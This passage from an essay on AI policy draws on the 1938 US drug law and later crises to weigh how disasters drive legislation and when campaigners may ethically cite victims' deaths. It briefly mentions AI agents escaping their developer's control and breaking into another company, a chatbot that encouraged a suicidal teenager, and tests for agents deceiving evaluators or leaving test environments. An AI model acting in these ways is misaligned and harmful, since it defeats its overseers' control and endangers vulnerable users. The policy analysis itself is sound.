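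Cavers also regretted that the drafters held conferences with the food and drug industries in April 1933 with no text ready to show them. He later thought this created a suspicion the drafters could never quite remove, and that waiting a few months to circulate a full draft would have made the bill easier to pass. His experience suggests that advocates should get to know the companies they want to regulate as well as the staff who write the bills.

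### Checking the examples

The essay's modern examples support the argument about preparation less clearly than the 1938 law does. The first is the American bank rescue of 2008. The essay traces its terms largely to a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis, but it seems to merge two documents. In April 2008 Treasury officials wrote a longer contingency memo about buying banks' bad mortgage assets. The three-page bill dates from 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It requested $700 billion and would have barred courts from reviewing how the Treasury spent it.

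The House rejected a longer version on 29 September. The law that passed on 3 October ran to more than a hundred pages and added oversight bodies and limits on executives' pay. Within two weeks the Treasury had decided to buy shares in banks, which the April memo had listed as an alternative, instead of buying their bad assets. Preparation helped officials make their request quickly and change course, but they did not use the solution they had put first, and the law's flexible wording may have been more useful than their plan.

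The second example concerns SolarWinds, an American software company. In December 2020 it became public that hackers working for Russia had hidden malicious code in the company's products and used it to enter government networks. Nine months earlier, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, had published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting cyber incidents. Congress passed such a law in March 2022.

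These dates are right, but 15 months is a long time for a policy window to stay open. Those months included the Colonial Pipeline attack, a failed attempt to put the reporting duty into the annual defence bill, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The law left the details to a federal agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. According to the essay, the government carried out about 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations over five years. If that figure is correct, the commission succeeded mainly through persistence, and SolarWinds was one of several events that helped.

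All the essay's examples are also successes. A fair test would start with all the prepared proposals, including the many that nobody remembers, and count how many became law after a crisis. The essay concedes that its examples all came from inside government, so they provide little evidence of what an outside campaign group, without the Treasury's direct access to congressional leaders, can achieve by preparing.

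### Whether the incident and the catastrophe share a cause

The analogy with 1938 may be weakest in the step from one harm to another. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, used the elixir to argue for a general law. He reminded the public of dinitrophenol, another new drug, which had killed and blinded people, and of cinchophen, a painkiller that damaged the liver. He could honestly connect these medicines because companies had sold all of them without adequate evidence that they were safe. Animal tests would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, and a general duty to test could protect people from the next unsafe drug.

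A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot has a less obvious connection to an AI system escaping human control. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, and the result can surprise them. OpenAI presumably did not want a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal boy, or agents that broke into another company. Both can be seen as failures to find out how a model will behave before relying on it. A duty to test models or report incidents, which the frontier laws already contain in some form, could apply to both.

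But the tests would have little in common. A company worried about suicide might simulate several weeks of conversation with a distressed teenager. A company worried about loss of control would check whether an agent deceives its evaluators or tries to leave its test environment. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other. Many of the remedies do not transfer either. For example, parental controls and a two-hour daily limit are useless against an agent working inside its developer's systems.

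The robocall and the Taylor Swift images have even less in common with loss of control, because the AI tools did what their users wanted, which was to deceive or humiliate others. The Hugging Face breach, in which models did escape their developer's control, is the closest match to the elixir, and a campaigner could follow Campbell's example after it without exaggerating. A chatbot death can honestly be used to argue for general duties to test and report, but it gives little reason to limit how much computing power a company uses or how far it automates its research.

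### The ethics of relying on disasters

Some people who want laws on frontier AI openly hope for a warning shot. Others on the same side find this callous, since the point of their work is to prevent disasters. They also think it encourages complacency, because even a deadly incident might not serve as a warning. For example, if an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment killed patients in several hospitals, one hospital could blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people might have stopped following the story.

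The elixir was much easier to trace. It was one product from one company, and the American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison within days of the first reports. After an AI incident, the company that built the system may hold most of the evidence and have good reasons to keep quiet. People who have never heard why such a failure might happen are also likely to accept the first plausible explanation.

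Campaigners can prepare for a disaster without wishing for one. Drafting a bill, meeting a senator's staff or explaining a risk harms nobody and is useful even if no disaster comes. The serious moral problem arises when a plan depends on the disaster. If campaigners hold back a modest proposal that could pass now because they expect to win a stronger one after a disaster, they accept deaths that the modest law might have prevented. Holding back a proposal is much easier to defend if legislators would reject it today anyway.

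Campaigners should also ask a victim's family before citing the death in support of a different cause. The mother who wrote to Roosevelt asked him to stop companies from selling such drugs, and the 1938 law did roughly that. Megan Garcia and the Raines have campaigned for protections from chatbots like the ones their sons used. Limits on automated AI research are a different cause, though the parents might well support them.

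Families sometimes object publicly to the political use of a relative's death. After Mollie Tibbetts, an Iowa student, was murdered in 2018, politicians cited her death in the immigration debate because the accused man was in the country illegally. Her father wrote a newspaper article asking them to stop. A similar objection from a bereaved parent would badly damage a campaign for frontier law, which has relied on groups such as parents' organizations to defend state AI laws in Congress. Campaigners can reduce the risk by telling families plainly which parts of a bill respond to their child's death and which address a different danger, and by accepting a family's refusal.
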